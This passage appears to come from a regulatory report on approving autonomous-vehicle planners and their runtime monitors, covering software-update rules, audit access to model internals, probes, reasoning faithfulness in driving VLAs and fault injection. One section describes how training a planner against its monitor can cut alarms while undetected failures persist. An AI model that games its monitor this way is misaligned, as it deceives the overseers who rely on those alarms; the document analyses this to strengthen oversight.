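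Suppose a monitor reads two of a planner's latents, scores them as 0.9 times the first plus 0.1 times the second, and raises an alarm above 0.5. When a pedestrian is close, the latents are 0.8 and 0.1, so the score is 0.73 and the monitor raises an alarm. Retraining the planner then swaps the two latents. The planner's later layers adapt to the swap, so its trajectory is identical, but the monitor now reads 0.1 and 0.8, which gives a score of 0.17 and no alarm.

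An update to the network could also have the less harmful effect of triggering constant false alarms, which engineers would quickly notice. Schotschneider and colleagues describe a monitor that records the range of each hidden value during training and flags anything outside it. After an update, ordinary scenes could produce values outside the old ranges. The survey lists preserving the network's certification as an advantage of external monitors, since they do not modify the network. But changing the network can still invalidate the monitor.

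An authority could require a new closed-loop test of every updated planner, with the existing monitor and threshold. Only the new planner's failures should count, because a monitor that catches the old planner's failures may still miss the new one's. The manufacturer would report how often the planner fails without a timely alarm, before and after the update. If the manufacturer retrains a latent monitor to match the new planner's latents, the authority should treat it as a new monitor and test it on failures that were not used in the retraining. The test requires more simulated driving as planners improve, since a planner that fails half as often needs twice as much driving to produce 299 failures.

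#### What the rules require for updates

UN Regulation No. 156 (R156) covers software updates to vehicles. The manufacturer needs an audited system for managing updates, including a record of which software versions belong to each approval. Before each update, the manufacturer must assess whether the change affects any approved system. If it does, the approval authority may ask for further tests. R156 regulates the update process but sets no performance limit for a planner or its monitor. A manufacturer that traces only changed files could list the monitor as unaffected by a planner update, so its assessment should also cover components that depend on the planner.

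Bennett Jones' *First Global Regulatory Framework For Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) says the new ADS rules assume that a car's software does not change its behaviour in real time by learning while driving. Under this assumption, individual cars do not gradually acquire different planners. GlobalAutoRegs reports that GRVA had already heard, in a discussion before its May 2021 session, that continuous learning in individual vehicles, as opposed to a whole fleet, was an unresolved issue. The assumption still allows manufacturers to collect data from cars, retrain the planner in a data centre and send every car the same new version. Mondaq's version of the Bennett Jones briefing adds that manufacturers must maintain processes for such software updates.

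UNECE's *Considerations on Artificial Intelligence in the context of road vehicles* (2024) recommends that updates to AI functions should not "significantly modify certified functions" without resuming certification. This is easier to apply to a new feature, such as driving on motorways, than to a retrained model with millions of slightly different weights. The work list for the second phase of the UN rules includes system updates and thresholds, so the drafting group may define more clearly how large an update must be to need approval again.

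Authorities already assess some changes to approved systems. For example, the RDW assessed and approved changes to Tesla's driver-assistance system, FSD Supervised, which was also renamed Tesla Assisted Driving.

#### The Dutch proposal

In October 2026 the Netherlands proposed to the UN's informal working group on AI that manufacturers run an audited AI management system alongside their existing systems for safety, cybersecurity and software updates. The management system would cover data, model development, validation, change control and monitoring in service. According to GlobalAutoRegs' summary, this would avoid the need for product-specific AI tests and for re-approval of model updates.

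There is a good case for the proposal. If an authority has to approve every retrained model, cars may keep making a known and dangerous mistake while the corrected version awaits approval. An audit can also find organisational problems that a technical service could miss when it tests a car on a track. GlobalAutoRegs reports that in April 2026 the UK proposed adding several such risks to the group's catalogue, including poor control of changes and a lack of independence between developers and the people who check their work.

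The main objection is that a well-managed process can still produce a worse combination of planner and monitor. In the example above, the engineers could have followed every procedure, recorded fewer planner failures and released the update. They would have found the increase in risk only by measuring the monitor's misses again. The school-bus incidents that continued after Waymo said its remedy was complete are another reason to be cautious about relying on a manufacturer's own judgement.

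Industry groups have warned that the legal consequences of challenging a certificate for a cybersecurity or ADS management system are unresolved. If a country found a serious flaw in a manufacturer's AI management system, it might likewise be unclear what should happen to vehicles that other authorities had approved based on the same certificate.

An authority could accept the management system and still require evidence for each update. Before the first approval, it would agree with the manufacturer on a set of tests, a limit on failures without an alarm, and the types of change covered. The manufacturer could release a covered update that met the limit immediately and send the results to the authority. Any other update would need re-approval. The US regulator for medical devices already lets manufacturers obtain similar advance agreement on planned changes to an AI device and on how they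 will validate them.

None of this is settled. GlobalAutoRegs reports that the AI group had its mandate extended by a year and is due to submit a formal document in June 2027.

### Training the planner against the monitor

Engineers may be tempted to optimize a planner for low monitor scores. They could train the planner to produce lower-scoring plans, have it choose the lowest-scoring of several candidate trajectories, or release whichever version triggers the fewest alarms. They could also do this unintentionally, by correcting the failures the monitor flags and never learning about the others. All four practices reduce the number of alarms, but they may not reduce the failures that the monitor can't detect.

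Suppose a planner has 100 failures in a test and the monitor catches 90 of them. Engineers then train the planner on the monitor's score until only nine detectable failures remain. If the other 81 have really gone, 19 failures are left and the monitor misses 10 of them. Its miss rate has risen from 10% to 53%, although the car is no more dangerous than before. If 10 of those 81 failures still happen but now escape detection, the monitor misses 20 of 29, or 69%. Alarms have fallen by 90%, but the number of failures without an alarm has doubled.

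The first outcome is acceptable if the authority knows about it. But a manufacturer might multiply the new, lower failure rate by the old 10% miss rate. It would then predict 1.9 undetected failures instead of the real 10 in the first case, and 2.9 instead of 20 in the second.

A latent monitor offers more opportunities for this kind of error than an output-only monitor. VAD's planning head turns 512 latents into a trajectory described by 12 numbers. For small changes, this calculation is approximately linear, so the latents can change in at least 500 independent directions without altering the trajectory. If moving the latents in one of these directions lowers the monitor's score, training can reduce the score while the car drives exactly as before. To lower an output-only monitor's score for the same vehicle state and command, the planner has to change its trajectory. That change might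 make the car safer, or it might only make a dangerous plan look smoother.

Planners that researchers optimise for rule-based driving scores provide indirect evidence. NAVSIM originally calculated its score as:

score = C × D × (5P + 5T + 2K) / 12

Here C is lower if the car causes a collision, D is zero if it leaves the drivable area, P measures progress, T measures whether the time to a possible collision is long enough, and K measures comfort. The formula has no term for traffic lights, so a planner could cross on red and still receive the maximum score, provided it did not hit anyone or come too close.

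*Hydra-MDP++* (2025), which trains a planner to imitate both human drivers and rule-based scores, added rules for traffic lights, lane keeping and a stricter form of comfort to address unsafe behaviour that the original rules did not capture. The blind spots of a learned monitor are much harder to find than the missing traffic-light rule, which anyone who knows the original formula can see.

A planner with a high score may also fail in unusual situations. The rule-based planner that scored 92 on nuPlan simulates several candidate trajectories and picks the best using rules similar to the benchmark's. *Can Vehicle Motion Planning Generalize to Realistic Long-tail Scenarios?* (2024) tested leading planners in rarer situations and found that neither rule-based nor learned planners could handle them safely. Those situations were harder for every planner, so the result does not separate the effect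 of optimising for the score from that of the added difficulty.

Evidence from driving scores also applies only partly to runtime monitors, because the scores use correct information about the scene, which a monitor doesn't have. To get direct evidence, researchers would have to train a planner against a monitor and then count its failures with a separate measure. Advani and colleagues left VAD's weights unchanged, and Mahato and Ren never updated OpenVLA, so neither experiment shows how a monitor performs against a planner trained to satisfy it.

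An authority should ask the manufacturer to declare every use of the monitor's score in training, in choosing trajectories or in deciding which version to release. It could then test successive versions in closed-loop scenarios that the developers have never seen, with the fallback switched off, and compare the changes in alarms and collisions. If alarms fell by 80% between two versions and collisions by only 20%, the planner would have improved mainly at avoiding alarms. The authority has to keep the scenarios secret and replace them regularly, because developers who learn the results can start to optimise for those scenarios too.

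## What examining a planner's internals can show an assessor

Secret test scenarios can show that a new planner still hits a dummy in its lane, but they seldom show why. The planner may have failed to detect the dummy, or it may have detected it and planned badly. Both errors can produce the same trajectory, so an assessor has to look inside the model to tell them apart. Researchers tried several ways of doing this on driving models in 2025 and 2026. So far, their methods are more useful for explaining failures than for proving that a planner is safe.

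### Five levels of assessor access

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes four kinds of access to an AI system. With black-box access, an auditor chooses inputs and sees only the outputs. Grey-box access adds some internal values. White-box access gives the auditor the whole model, including its weights (the numbers it learned in training), and the ability to retrain it. Outside-the-box access covers documents, code, training data and the developer's own test results.

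An authority could request access to a driving planner at five levels. The table applies each level to the pedestrian the planner did not detect. Activations are the values that latents take for a given input.

| Level | What the assessor receives | A question it can answer | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Design documents** | Architecture, sources of training data, internal test results | Did the manufacturer test the planner with partly hidden pedestrians? | Whether the planner learned to recognise them |
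| **Logged intermediate outputs** | Detected objects, lanes and predicted movements from past drives | Was the pedestrian on the object list? | Whether the latents contained information that the list left out |
| **Queries on chosen inputs** | The planner's trajectories in scenes that the assessor selects | At what distance and in what light does the car fail to stop? | Why it fails |
| **Recorded activations** | The latents' values in a set of scenes | Do the latents change when the pedestrian is there? | Whether the planner uses the difference |
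| **Full weights with training data** | A model that the assessor can run, alter and retrain | Does the plan change if the assessor supplies the missing information? | Whether the answer holds in scenes that nobody examined |

A higher level does not always include the levels listed above it in the table. For example, a manufacturer could hand over recorded activations from 1,000 scenes it chose itself and leave out the difficult ones. Recordings are much stronger evidence if the assessor also has the right to choose the scenes.

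### Novelty scores on activations

A novelty score measures how much the activations in a new scene differ from those in the training scenes. The simplest method records each activation's range across the training scenes and flags any new scene with a value outside those ranges. Other methods group the training scenes into clusters and measure the new scene's distance from the nearest cluster. Schotschneider and colleagues also describe a method that combines several sets of ranges, so it can exclude the empty space between groups of familiar scenes.

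> **Example: A box and two clusters**
>
> A planner has two latents. Both are near 0.1 in its daytime training scenes and near 0.9 at night. In a new scene, the first latent is 0.1 and the second is 0.9. Each value is within that latent's training range, so a single box accepts the scene. A cluster method would flag it, because the scene is 0.8 away from the centre of both clusters.

An assessor could use these scores to choose tests, for example by scoring 100,000 recorded scenes and restaging the 50 most unusual ones on a track. The assessor would still judge from the track tests whether the car behaves safely. However, novelty barely predicted VAD's failures, so for some planners, choosing scenes this way may be little better than choosing them at random.

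The result also depends on how researchers condense the activations, for example by averaging them as Advani and colleagues did for VAD. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) cites a study of five robot models in which averaging activations over positions destroyed information critical for the robots' actions, although reconstruction quality remained high. An assessor who receives only averaged activations could wrongly conclude that the planner had no information about a small object.

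### Probes for whether an object is represented

A probe is a small model that tries to read one fact from the activations, such as whether a pedestrian is in the lane. An assessor would use one in four steps:

1. Record the planner's activations in scenes where the fact is known, for example with and without a dummy.
2. Train a simple model to predict the fact from the activations. A linear model, which only adds up weighted values, is a common choice because a large network might work out the answer for itself.
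3. Test the probe on new scenes.
4. Train the same type of model on the planner's raw inputs, and another on meaningless labels. If these do equally well, the probe's success says little about what the planner has learned.

In *What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving*, Jeon, Kim and colleagues (2026) probed three driving models. One had learned by imitating human drivers and another by trial and error in simulation. The third, SMART, predicts the movements of several vehicles. They divided the area around the car into 64 squares and trained probes to predict which square another vehicle would occupy one to four seconds later. With more training data, the first two models became better at ignoring distant vehicles, but they still didn't clearly separate nearby vehicles that were approaching from those moving away.

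The most worrying result was that, in simulated collisions, a clear signal for the area close to the car appeared in the imitation model only in the last second before impact. That is too late for a car travelling at 10 m/s, which needs 1.33 seconds' warning to stop with hard braking. The trial-and-error model showed a similar pattern, although there were far fewer collisions to analyse.

These probes were too coarse to answer the question about the undetected pedestrian. Each square was 12.5 metres wide, so someone standing in the lane and someone on the pavement could be in the same square. The imitation and trial-and-error models also received the positions of other vehicles directly, not camera images. The experiment therefore covers how a model uses information about other vehicles, not whether it can detect them.

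A probe may miss information that the planner holds in a form a simple model cannot decode. It may also find information that the planner holds but does not use.

### Interventions on the latents

An assessor can test whether a planner uses a piece of information by changing that information and seeing what happens to the plan. Jeon and colleagues first used their probes to find which change in the activations corresponds to "another vehicle will be in this square". They made that change to one vehicle's activations only, then used a second probe, further along the network, to read where the model planned to drive.

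In some cases, researchers moved another vehicle's predicted position onto the car's path to see whether the model would plan around it. In others, they corrected a wrong prediction. The decoded plan changed in 113 of 181 cases (62%): 36 of 59 for the imitation model, 37 of 58 for the trial-and-error model and 40 of 64 for SMART. Corrections often led to a better plan, but only 34 cases tested a correction, and only five of those involved the trial-and-error model.

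The second probe decoded a plan from the model's latents, so the percentages do not measure how often the car would have avoided a collision. An assessor should run the model forward from the altered activations to its final trajectory, then repeat the test with random changes of the same size. If random changes moved the trajectory just as often, the response would not be specific to the other vehicle.

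Häon, Stocking and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Steering Vision-Language-Action Models*, found patterns of activations linked to speed and direction in models that control robots. By changing these patterns, they could directly alter the robots' behaviour in real time without retraining the models.

Another technique, activation patching, copies activations from one run of a model into another. A technical service would run the planner once with a pedestrian dummy in the lane and once without, then copy some of the activations from the first run into the second. If the planner then slowed down on the empty road, the copied activations would contain information about the dummy that affects the plan.

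### Tracing a failure to perception or planning

Together, the object list, a probe and an intervention can narrow down where a failure began:

| Object list | Probe | Intervention | Likely location of the fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian missing | Finds no trace | Adding the pedestrian makes the car stop | Sensing or perception |
| Pedestrian missing | Finds the pedestrian | Strengthening the signal makes the car stop | The step that turns latents into objects or passes them to the planner |
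| Pedestrian present | Finds the pedestrian | Strengthening the signal changes nothing | Planning |

The remedy depends on where the fault is. If the planner's latents contain no trace of a pedestrian, a monitor that reads them will not help, and the car needs better perception or an independent checker. If the pedestrian is on the object list, even a simple monitor that reads this list could raise an alarm. But more than one part can be at fault, and an intervention on the planner's internals may produce a combination of values that never occurs in real driving.

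Replacing the planner is another way to separate the two parts. *ReDrive* (2026) presents a training method that aims to improve the features a model extracts from camera images. To check whether the features had improved, the researchers froze the network that produces them and trained a new planner on top. The new planner scored 90.2 on a driving-quality benchmark, compared with 86.7 with the features from before this training. Training both parts together gave 90.4, so most of the improvement came from the features.

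An assessor could do the same with a set of failures. If a new planner avoided the pedestrian using the same frozen features, those features must have contained the information, and the original planner must have failed to use it. If the new planner also failed, the result would be less clear, because the features might lack the information or the new planner might need more training. This test requires the weights and suitable training data, so only an assessor with the highest level of access could run it.

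An assessor must also check whether an attribution describes the planner or its monitor. Liang and colleagues deleted some of the vectors that their latent monitor reads from the planner DriveTransformer. Deleting the vectors for the car itself reduced the share of failures the monitor caught from 68.1% to 41.1%, while deleting the map vectors made almost no difference. These results show which vectors the monitor relies on, but not what caused the planner to fail, because the planner still received all its vectors. The researchers say that causal claims need further analysis with interventions.

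### Planners that explain themselves in words

A vision-language-action model (VLA) takes in camera images and produces both a trajectory and text, such as "slowing down for a pedestrian." An assessor can read this text without examining the planner's internals, but it is useful as an explanation only if it reflects what determines the trajectory.

Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, tested whether the trajectories of four VLAs depend on the reasoning the models write. They let each model write its reasoning, edited the text, and had the model produce a trajectory from the edited version and the same images. One edit deleted the text, and another changed the stated decision, for example from passing a truck on the left to passing it on the right.

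Any change of wording might disturb the model a little, so the researchers also tested a paraphrase with the same meaning and subtracted its effect. For comparison, they measured how far the trajectory moved when they blanked the cameras. The table gives the average movement in metres and the share of cases in which the car went to the side named in its original text.

| Model | Text deleted | Decision changed | Cameras blanked | Went to the stated side |
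|---|---|---|---|---|
| **AutoVLA** | 0.45 | 0.20 | 2.37 | 187 of 202 (93%) |
| **ORION** | 0.18 | −0.02 | 2.41 | Too few cases |
| **Alpamayo-R1** | 0.22 | 0.48 | 3.24 | 59 of 121 (49%) |
| **Alpamayo-1.5** | 0.01 | 0.64 | 3.28 | 71 of 155 (46%) |

AutoVLA's text usually names the side the car will go to, but changing the decision in the text moves the trajectory less than deleting the text does. The text can therefore describe the plan accurately without controlling it. Changing the decision has the largest effect in Alpamayo-1.5, about 19% of the effect of blanking the cameras, yet that model's original text predicts which side the car will go to no better than chance. A monitor that flagged every disagreement between text and trajectory would have flagged 84 of its 155 plans, whether or not they were dangerous.

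A weak response to edited text can be a good sign. If the text falsely states the road is clear while the cameras show a pedestrian, a safe model should ignore the text. Even then, a weak response means the text does not determine the plan. The figures on whether the trajectory went to the stated side also need care, because the researchers judged the side by where the trajectory ended. On a road that bends right, a car could move slightly left within its lane, as stated, and still end up to the right.

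Manalu and colleagues also erased objects from the images. In every case they examined, the new text no longer treated the erased object as present. This is encouraging because it indicates the text responds to what the cameras show. But the new trajectory did not always match the new text.

Other experiments also found a weak link between models' text output and their plans. *More Than Meets the Eye?* (2025) reports that training models without written reasoning changed their planning scores only slightly, while removing information about the car's motion and route lowered them sharply. *CausalDriveBench* (Chembu, Rao and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on what was influencing the car in recorded scenes and what would happen if something changed. The best model answered 70.6% of the questions correctly, and four scored below chance. Models that answered better did not reliably produce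 more accurate trajectories, although a comparison of so few models could miss a moderate link.

Future planners may also stop writing out their reasoning, because producing long texts is too slow while driving. *Beyond Textual Chain-of-Thought* (2026), a survey, describes designs that move the reasoning into hidden states and raises the question of how to verify it there. It calls for tests that change the reasoning and observe the effect on the driving. Until a manufacturer has done such tests, an assessor should treat a planner's stated reason as a hypothesis about why it acted, including after a crash.

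### The argument about black-box audits

Casper and colleagues argue that black-box access is not enough for a rigorous audit of any AI system. An auditor can try only a tiny fraction of the possible inputs, limited to those they think of, and can't study parts of the system separately. A developer who knows the tests can also adjust the model's answers to them without fixing the underlying problem.

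Casper and colleagues also make the more general point that a finite number of queries can prove that a failure exists but, without further assumptions, cannot prove that none exists. For example, the 299 failures needed for a 1% limit on a monitor's misses support that limit only if they resemble failures on the road. Casper and colleagues think that understanding the model's internal processes can provide further evidence that a type of failure will not occur, but they acknowledge that scaling up this kind of analysis is still an open problem.

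*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (Cen and Alur, 2024) argues that regulators should start with black-box access. An auditor who observes a bad output can attribute it to the system with certainty, while other kinds of evidence are less conclusive. If a car hits a test dummy, an assessor can call that a failure without understanding the planner's internal representations. The same test works for every type of planner and every new version, and it reveals fewer trade secrets than examining the planner's internals would.

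The two papers disagree less than their titles suggest. Cen and Alur agree that black-box access has blind spots and is sometimes insufficient, for example when an auditor has to judge the developer's practices. They object mainly to routine demands for full access, because an audit that has to work for many systems can't be tailored to the details of each one. Casper and colleagues want access to increase with the level of scrutiny.

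Cen and Alur suggest treating an audit as a hypothesis test. The auditor decides what to presume, who has to disprove it and how much error to accept, and then works out what evidence the test needs. An assessor can test a manufacturer's claim that its car stops for pedestrians in fog with queries alone. But if the manufacturer claims that its planner recognises pedestrians in fog but brakes late because of a planning error, the assessor needs activations to check what happens inside the model.

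Neither paper is specifically about driving, and Casper and colleagues draw many of their examples from language models. An approval authority also has options that a chatbot auditor lacks, such as a test track and an independent checker on the vehicle, which reduce its need for white-box access.

### What access can add

Internal access is especially useful after a crash. In the Uber case, investigators could read how the ADS had classified the pedestrian at each moment. An end-to-end planner may leave no such record. If the manufacturer keeps the exact software version and the car stores its sensor data, an investigator can replay the crash and recreate all the activations, so the car does not have to store them. Replay works only if the same inputs produce the same result, and Japan has raised reproducibility as a concern with end-to-end systems.

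An assessor with access to a planner's weights can also find shortcuts that ordinary tests miss, by calculating which small changes to a camera image would most weaken the planner's response to a pedestrian. Without the weights, the assessor has to guess which conditions to test, and ten positions, ten kinds of clothing and ten lighting conditions already make 1,000 combinations. If the calculation points to dark clothing against a hedge, the technical service can put a dummy in dark clothing in front of a hedge and see whether the car stops. Although the assessor used the model's internals to choose the test, a manufacturer can't dismiss the result as a matter of interpretation.

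Some shortcuts can be detected without examining a planner's internals. When Jeon and colleagues removed all other vehicles from simulated scenes, the models left the road more often and made less progress, even though the driving should have become easier. The models had apparently learned to rely on surrounding traffic. The researchers needed only to choose the scenes and observe the driving. An authority should try such tests before it asks for the planner's latent representations.

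A third use is to check whether a planner and its checker are independent. Design documents and training data can show whether the same drives or labels went into both. With access to the weights, an assessor can test this more directly by designing inputs that make the planner fail and seeing whether the checker fails on them too. Casper and colleagues report that inputs designed to make one model fail often make others fail.

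Suppose a manufacturer claims that its planner and the checker monitoring it fail independently. To test this, an assessor uses the planner's weights to create 200 images in which the planner overlooks a visible pedestrian. The checker's camera detector normally misses 1% of pedestrians, but it misses the pedestrian in 60 of these images, or 30%. The two models therefore share weaknesses that their separate test results did not reveal. The images are artificial, so the 30% does not predict how often both would fail in traffic, but the manufacturer should have to explain it.

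### Objections to requiring access

The main difficulty is that there is no accepted pass mark for a planner's internal representations. If a probe finds the pedestrian in 96% of scenes, an authority has no basis for deciding whether that is enough, or whether a planner with 99% would be safer. Jeon and colleagues found that some plans stayed close to the correct path even though the model's predictions about other vehicles were imperfect. A poor probe result is a reason to run more tests, but not enough on its own to refuse approval.

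The methods can also produce convincing but wrong answers. In *Runtime Verification for Deep Learning Systems*, Torpmann-Hagen, Riegler and colleagues cite research showing that explanations of neural networks are often misleading and that small, deliberate changes to the input can easily distort them. Reasonable methods may also disagree. When Liang and colleagues removed the vectors for other road users and retrained their monitor, it caught 50.6% of failures, up from 49.7%. When they deleted the same vectors without retraining and tested on new routes, the share caught fell from 68.1% to 63.1%. An assessor who saw only one of these results could draw the wrong conclusion about how much the vectors matter.

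Retraining a planner can change what its latents represent, so an assessor may have to train new probes for every version, whereas a track test with a dummy can stay the same. This makes internal examination time-consuming as a routine requirement, and an authority could use that time to run many more simulated scenarios.

Confidentiality is another objection. A planner's weights may be a company's most valuable asset, and activations can reveal some of them. Casper and colleagues warn that an outsider might reconstruct weights from certain combinations of weights and activations, although a small sample of weights is unlikely to pose much risk.

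The problem becomes harder when the carmaker buys its planner from a supplier. The British paper of October 2026 discusses approving an ADS as a separate technical unit, as regulators already do with lights and tyres. It lists withheld information as a difficulty. Another, according to GlobalAutoRegs' summary, is splitting the requirements between the companies. Whether an ADS stops in time depends on the vehicle's brakes and the position of its sensors, so a supplier can't demonstrate everything alone. The paper suggests shared requirements for safety management and validation in complete vehicles. A duty to disclose the weights would achieve little if it applied only to a carmaker that never receives them.

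Few people can examine a planner's internals. Cen and Alur point out that auditors have limited budgets and technical expertise. An authority that receives 512 latents but has nobody to analyse them gains very little, and it may give the public the false impression that it has inspected the planner thoroughly.

### Secure inspection and outside assessors

Technical measures can solve most of the confidentiality problem. Casper and colleagues describe an arrangement in which the model stays on the developer's computers and the auditor sends in analyses to run. The auditor can read activations, alter them and retrain the model, but can't copy the weights. Auditors could first develop their methods on a mock version of the model and data. Designing an interface that is both flexible and secure is still a research problem, so some inspections may have to happen at the manufacturer's premises.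 The International Atomic Energy Agency inspects nuclear facilities this way, with more than 300 inspectors.

Legal rules can cover the remaining risk. Financial auditors already see confidential information under contracts that restrict its use, and they can face legal penalties for misusing it. Casper and colleagues also recommend a procedure in which a developer can challenge a particular request and someone else decides. If another company supplies the planner, that company could give the technical service access directly, without revealing anything to the carmaker.

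Outside specialists could provide the missing expertise, but it matters who chooses and pays them. Cen and Alur distinguish external auditors, who are hired by the company, from third-party auditors, who are not. A specialist who depends on a manufacturer for future contracts may be reluctant to report troubling probe results. An authority could avoid this by choosing the specialist itself and charging the cost to the applicant.

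Authorities could also share what they learn. A new UN workshop on putting R185 and GTR 26 into practice, co-chaired by Canada, France and Japan, first met on 15 October 2026. According to GlobalAutoRegs, its tasks include exchanging best practices and recommending amendments. If one authority found that a probe had missed an obvious fault, the workshop would be a good place to warn the others before they relied on the same method.

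## The evidence file for a planner and its monitor

Recordings of a planner's latents can help explain a failure, but most of the evidence for approval has to come from tests. The applicant submits this evidence in the safety case. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues, 2021) includes a template for a safety monitor built around a machine-learning component. According to the National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025), a functional safety assessment starts with the hazards and turns to safeguards later. A manufacturer that starts with its monitor instead may list only the hazards the monitor can detect.

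### Linking each hazard to a monitor and a fallback

| Hazard | Signal that reveals it | Monitor that reads the signal | Time available for the alarm | Fallback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Undetected pedestrian**, 25 m ahead of a car at 10 m/s | A solid object in the lane, detected by sensors separate from the planner's | Independent checker | 1.2 s | Brake to a stop at 6 m/s² |
| **Planned bend too tight for the speed**, with a radius of 40 m, 50 m ahead of a car at 20 m/s | The car's speed and the curve of its planned path | Output-only monitor | 0.5 s | Brake at 4 m/s² to 12.6 m/s before the bend |
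| **Moving off past a school bus** with its stop arm out | The stop arm and flashing lights | Checker that recognises these signals and contains the traffic rule | Until the car starts to move | Stay stopped |

The times allow half a second for the brakes to act. In the second row, taking the bend at 20 m/s would need a sideways acceleration of 10 m/s², more than most tyres can provide. At 12.6 m/s it needs only 4 m/s². Slowing to that speed takes 30 metres, and the car covers another 10 metres before the brakes act. That leaves 10 metres, or half a second, for the alarm.

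A full table would cover every hazard in the ODD, and an empty cell would count against approval. For a child hidden behind a parked van, the monitor's cell would be empty if no component tracks hidden areas. The manufacturer would have to add such a component or make the car drive more slowly past parked vans.

The standards organisation ASTM has a formula for this kind of coverage in F3269, its *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021). The standard is for drones with complex software that nobody has certified in the usual way. As in Simplex, a monitor can switch to a fallback, here called the recovery function. In plain words, the formula is:

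coverage = situations that at least one monitor detects ∩ situations that at least one fallback can handle

The symbol ∩ means that both conditions must hold. If the monitors detect 95 of 100 types of dangerous situation and the fallbacks can handle 90, coverage is between 85 and 90 types. The designer must make sure that the drone relies on the monitors and fallbacks only in situations that both cover.

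The formula counts a situation as covered if any fallback would work, but the vehicle still has to choose the right one. After the first impact in the Cruise case, the car unsafely pulled over when it could have safely stayed still. The manufacturer should therefore name a fallback for each hazard, not just list the fallbacks the car has.

### What the technical standards require

F3269 permits monitors that don't read internal values. The monitor must evaluate the complex software's output, the output after any switch to a fallback, the aircraft's behaviour, or a combination of these. ASTM lists the ability to use components whose source code is unavailable as a benefit. But the monitor must also detect behaviour that will take the aircraft out of a safe state. In a car, an output-only monitor cannot do that when there is an undetected pedestrian ahead.

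The monitor must also use only data that engineers have assured or that a separate component has checked. These checks can reject a corrupted entry in a planner's object list but can't restore a missing one. The standard's main example, a system that stops aircraft from flying into the ground, avoids this difficulty because hills don't move, so engineers can map them in advance.

ASTM also recommends setting an acceptable false-alarm rate and warns designers not to use a monitor to make up for poorly designed software. The file should therefore include the planner's own failure rate. The 2021 edition was still active in March 2026.

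UL 4600 is a standard for the safety cases of vehicles that drive without human supervision. Its third edition (UL, 2023) was still the latest in June 2026. It lists topics, called prompt elements, and the manufacturer has to consider each one and argue that the risk is acceptable. The standard's scope includes misleading sensor data, biased training data and inaccurate simulation.

Excluding a condition from the ODD does not remove this duty. If a car is not meant to drive in snow, the safety case still has to cover unexpected snow, for example with evidence that the car can stop in its lane and that such stops will be rare. But UL states that UL 4600 has no pass/fail criteria for safety, so a manufacturer can conform to it without meeting any particular limit on missed alarms.

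Three ISO documents cover other parts of the problem:

- **ISO 21448 (2022)** deals with hazards that arise without a fault. The manufacturer looks for triggering conditions, such as low sun, and sets acceptance criteria for the remaining risk. Testing and field monitoring should uncover hazardous scenarios that nobody had thought of. UL asks whether the usual machine-learning metrics suit this kind of safety analysis. AUROC is a good reason for doubt, because it gives a missed pedestrian the same weight as a harmless speed error.
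- **ISO/PAS 8800 (2024)** covers AI in road vehicles, so it applies to a learned monitor as well as to the planner. According to UL's *Safety-Related Systems in Road Vehicles with Artificial Intelligence* (2025), it addresses the properties and risk factors behind poor performance and malfunctions. It is a publicly available specification, a type of ISO document with a limited life, so applicants should check that it is still valid.
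- **ISO/TS 5083 (2025)** covers the design, verification and validation of a complete ADS. Evidence submitted under it should show how the planner, monitor and fallback work together in the vehicle.

All these documents are voluntary unless a law or authority makes them binding. The next table separates what these documents and the approval rules already require from what an authority would have to add.

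| Item | Purpose | Form | Result that counts against approval | Existing requirement or proposal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Hazard table** | Find hazards that have no monitor or no suitable fallback | One row for each hazard in the ODD | An empty cell or too little time for the alarm | ISO 21448 and UL 4600 require hazard analysis; this table is a proposal |
| **Fault injection** | Check the response to broken or misleading components | A log of each fault and what the car did | The car keeps driving after its monitor has failed | F3269 requires designers to handle monitor failures in drones; these tests are a proposal |
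| **Sealed test** | Prevent tuning to the test | One run on scenarios that only the assessor knows | More misses or false alarms than agreed | Proposal |
| **Split results** | Find weaknesses that an average hides | Both error rates for each manoeuvre and road type | One category exceeds its limit | Proposal |
| **Paired test** | Measure what latents add | The same failures, with and without latents | Latents reveal serious failures that the car's monitor misses | Proposal |
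| **Fallback tests** | Check that an alarm makes the car safer | Track and simulator runs that trigger each fallback | A fallback causes a collision or ends in a dangerous place | R185 and EU rules cover the response to failures; separate tests of every fallback are a proposal |
| **In-service search** | Find missed alarms | A plan and regular results | The operator reviews only events that the monitor flagged | R185 requires monitoring; counting unflagged events is a proposal |

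### Injecting faults into sensors, planner and monitor

*FaultGene* (2026) describes a rig that connects real computing hardware to simulated driving. Testers can delay sensor data, change a sensor's recorded position or angle, and flip individual bits in the processors. The errors then spread through later calculations, as they would on the road.

Even a small error in a sensor's recorded angle can be dangerous. If a lidar's angle is wrong by 3°, an object 25 metres away appears 1.3 metres to one side. A pedestrian in the middle of the lane would then appear just outside the path of a car 1.9 metres wide, and an independent checker could accept the plan. The applicant should increase the error step by step and report the angle at which the checker first misses the test dummy. The car should detect the misalignment before the error reaches that angle.

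Testers can also change what the software perceives, as in *Injecting Hallucinations in Autonomous Vehicles* (2025). For example, they could delete a dummy from the planner's object list while leaving the checker's sensors alone. This creates a missed detection on demand and tests whether the checker works without the planner's list.

For faults in the planner's output, an applicant could copy the record used by Tsai and Hariri (2026), in *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving*. It gives the type of fault, the condition that starts it, its duration, its severity and the expected hazard. In simulation, they made a planner skip checkpoints, enter restricted areas or fall too far behind to finish its trip. Each monitor faced 108 runs:

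| Monitor | Faults detected | Successful trips | Fallbacks per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| **None** | 0% | 44% | 0 |
| **Collision risk only (Simplex type)** | 0% | 44% | 1.4 |
| **Trip rules, current moment only** | 41% | 44% | 30.3 |
| **Collision risk and trip rules, predicted ahead** | 59% | 73% | 5.4 |

The faults were not designed to cause collisions, so the collision monitor's zero does not mean it failed at its own task. It does show that a monitor can pass every collision test and still allow a car to enter a closed freeway lane. The monitor in the third row detected 41% of the faults but often intervened too late, so no more trips succeeded than without a monitor. Because detection rates alone can mislead in this way, a fault log should include what happened after each alarm.

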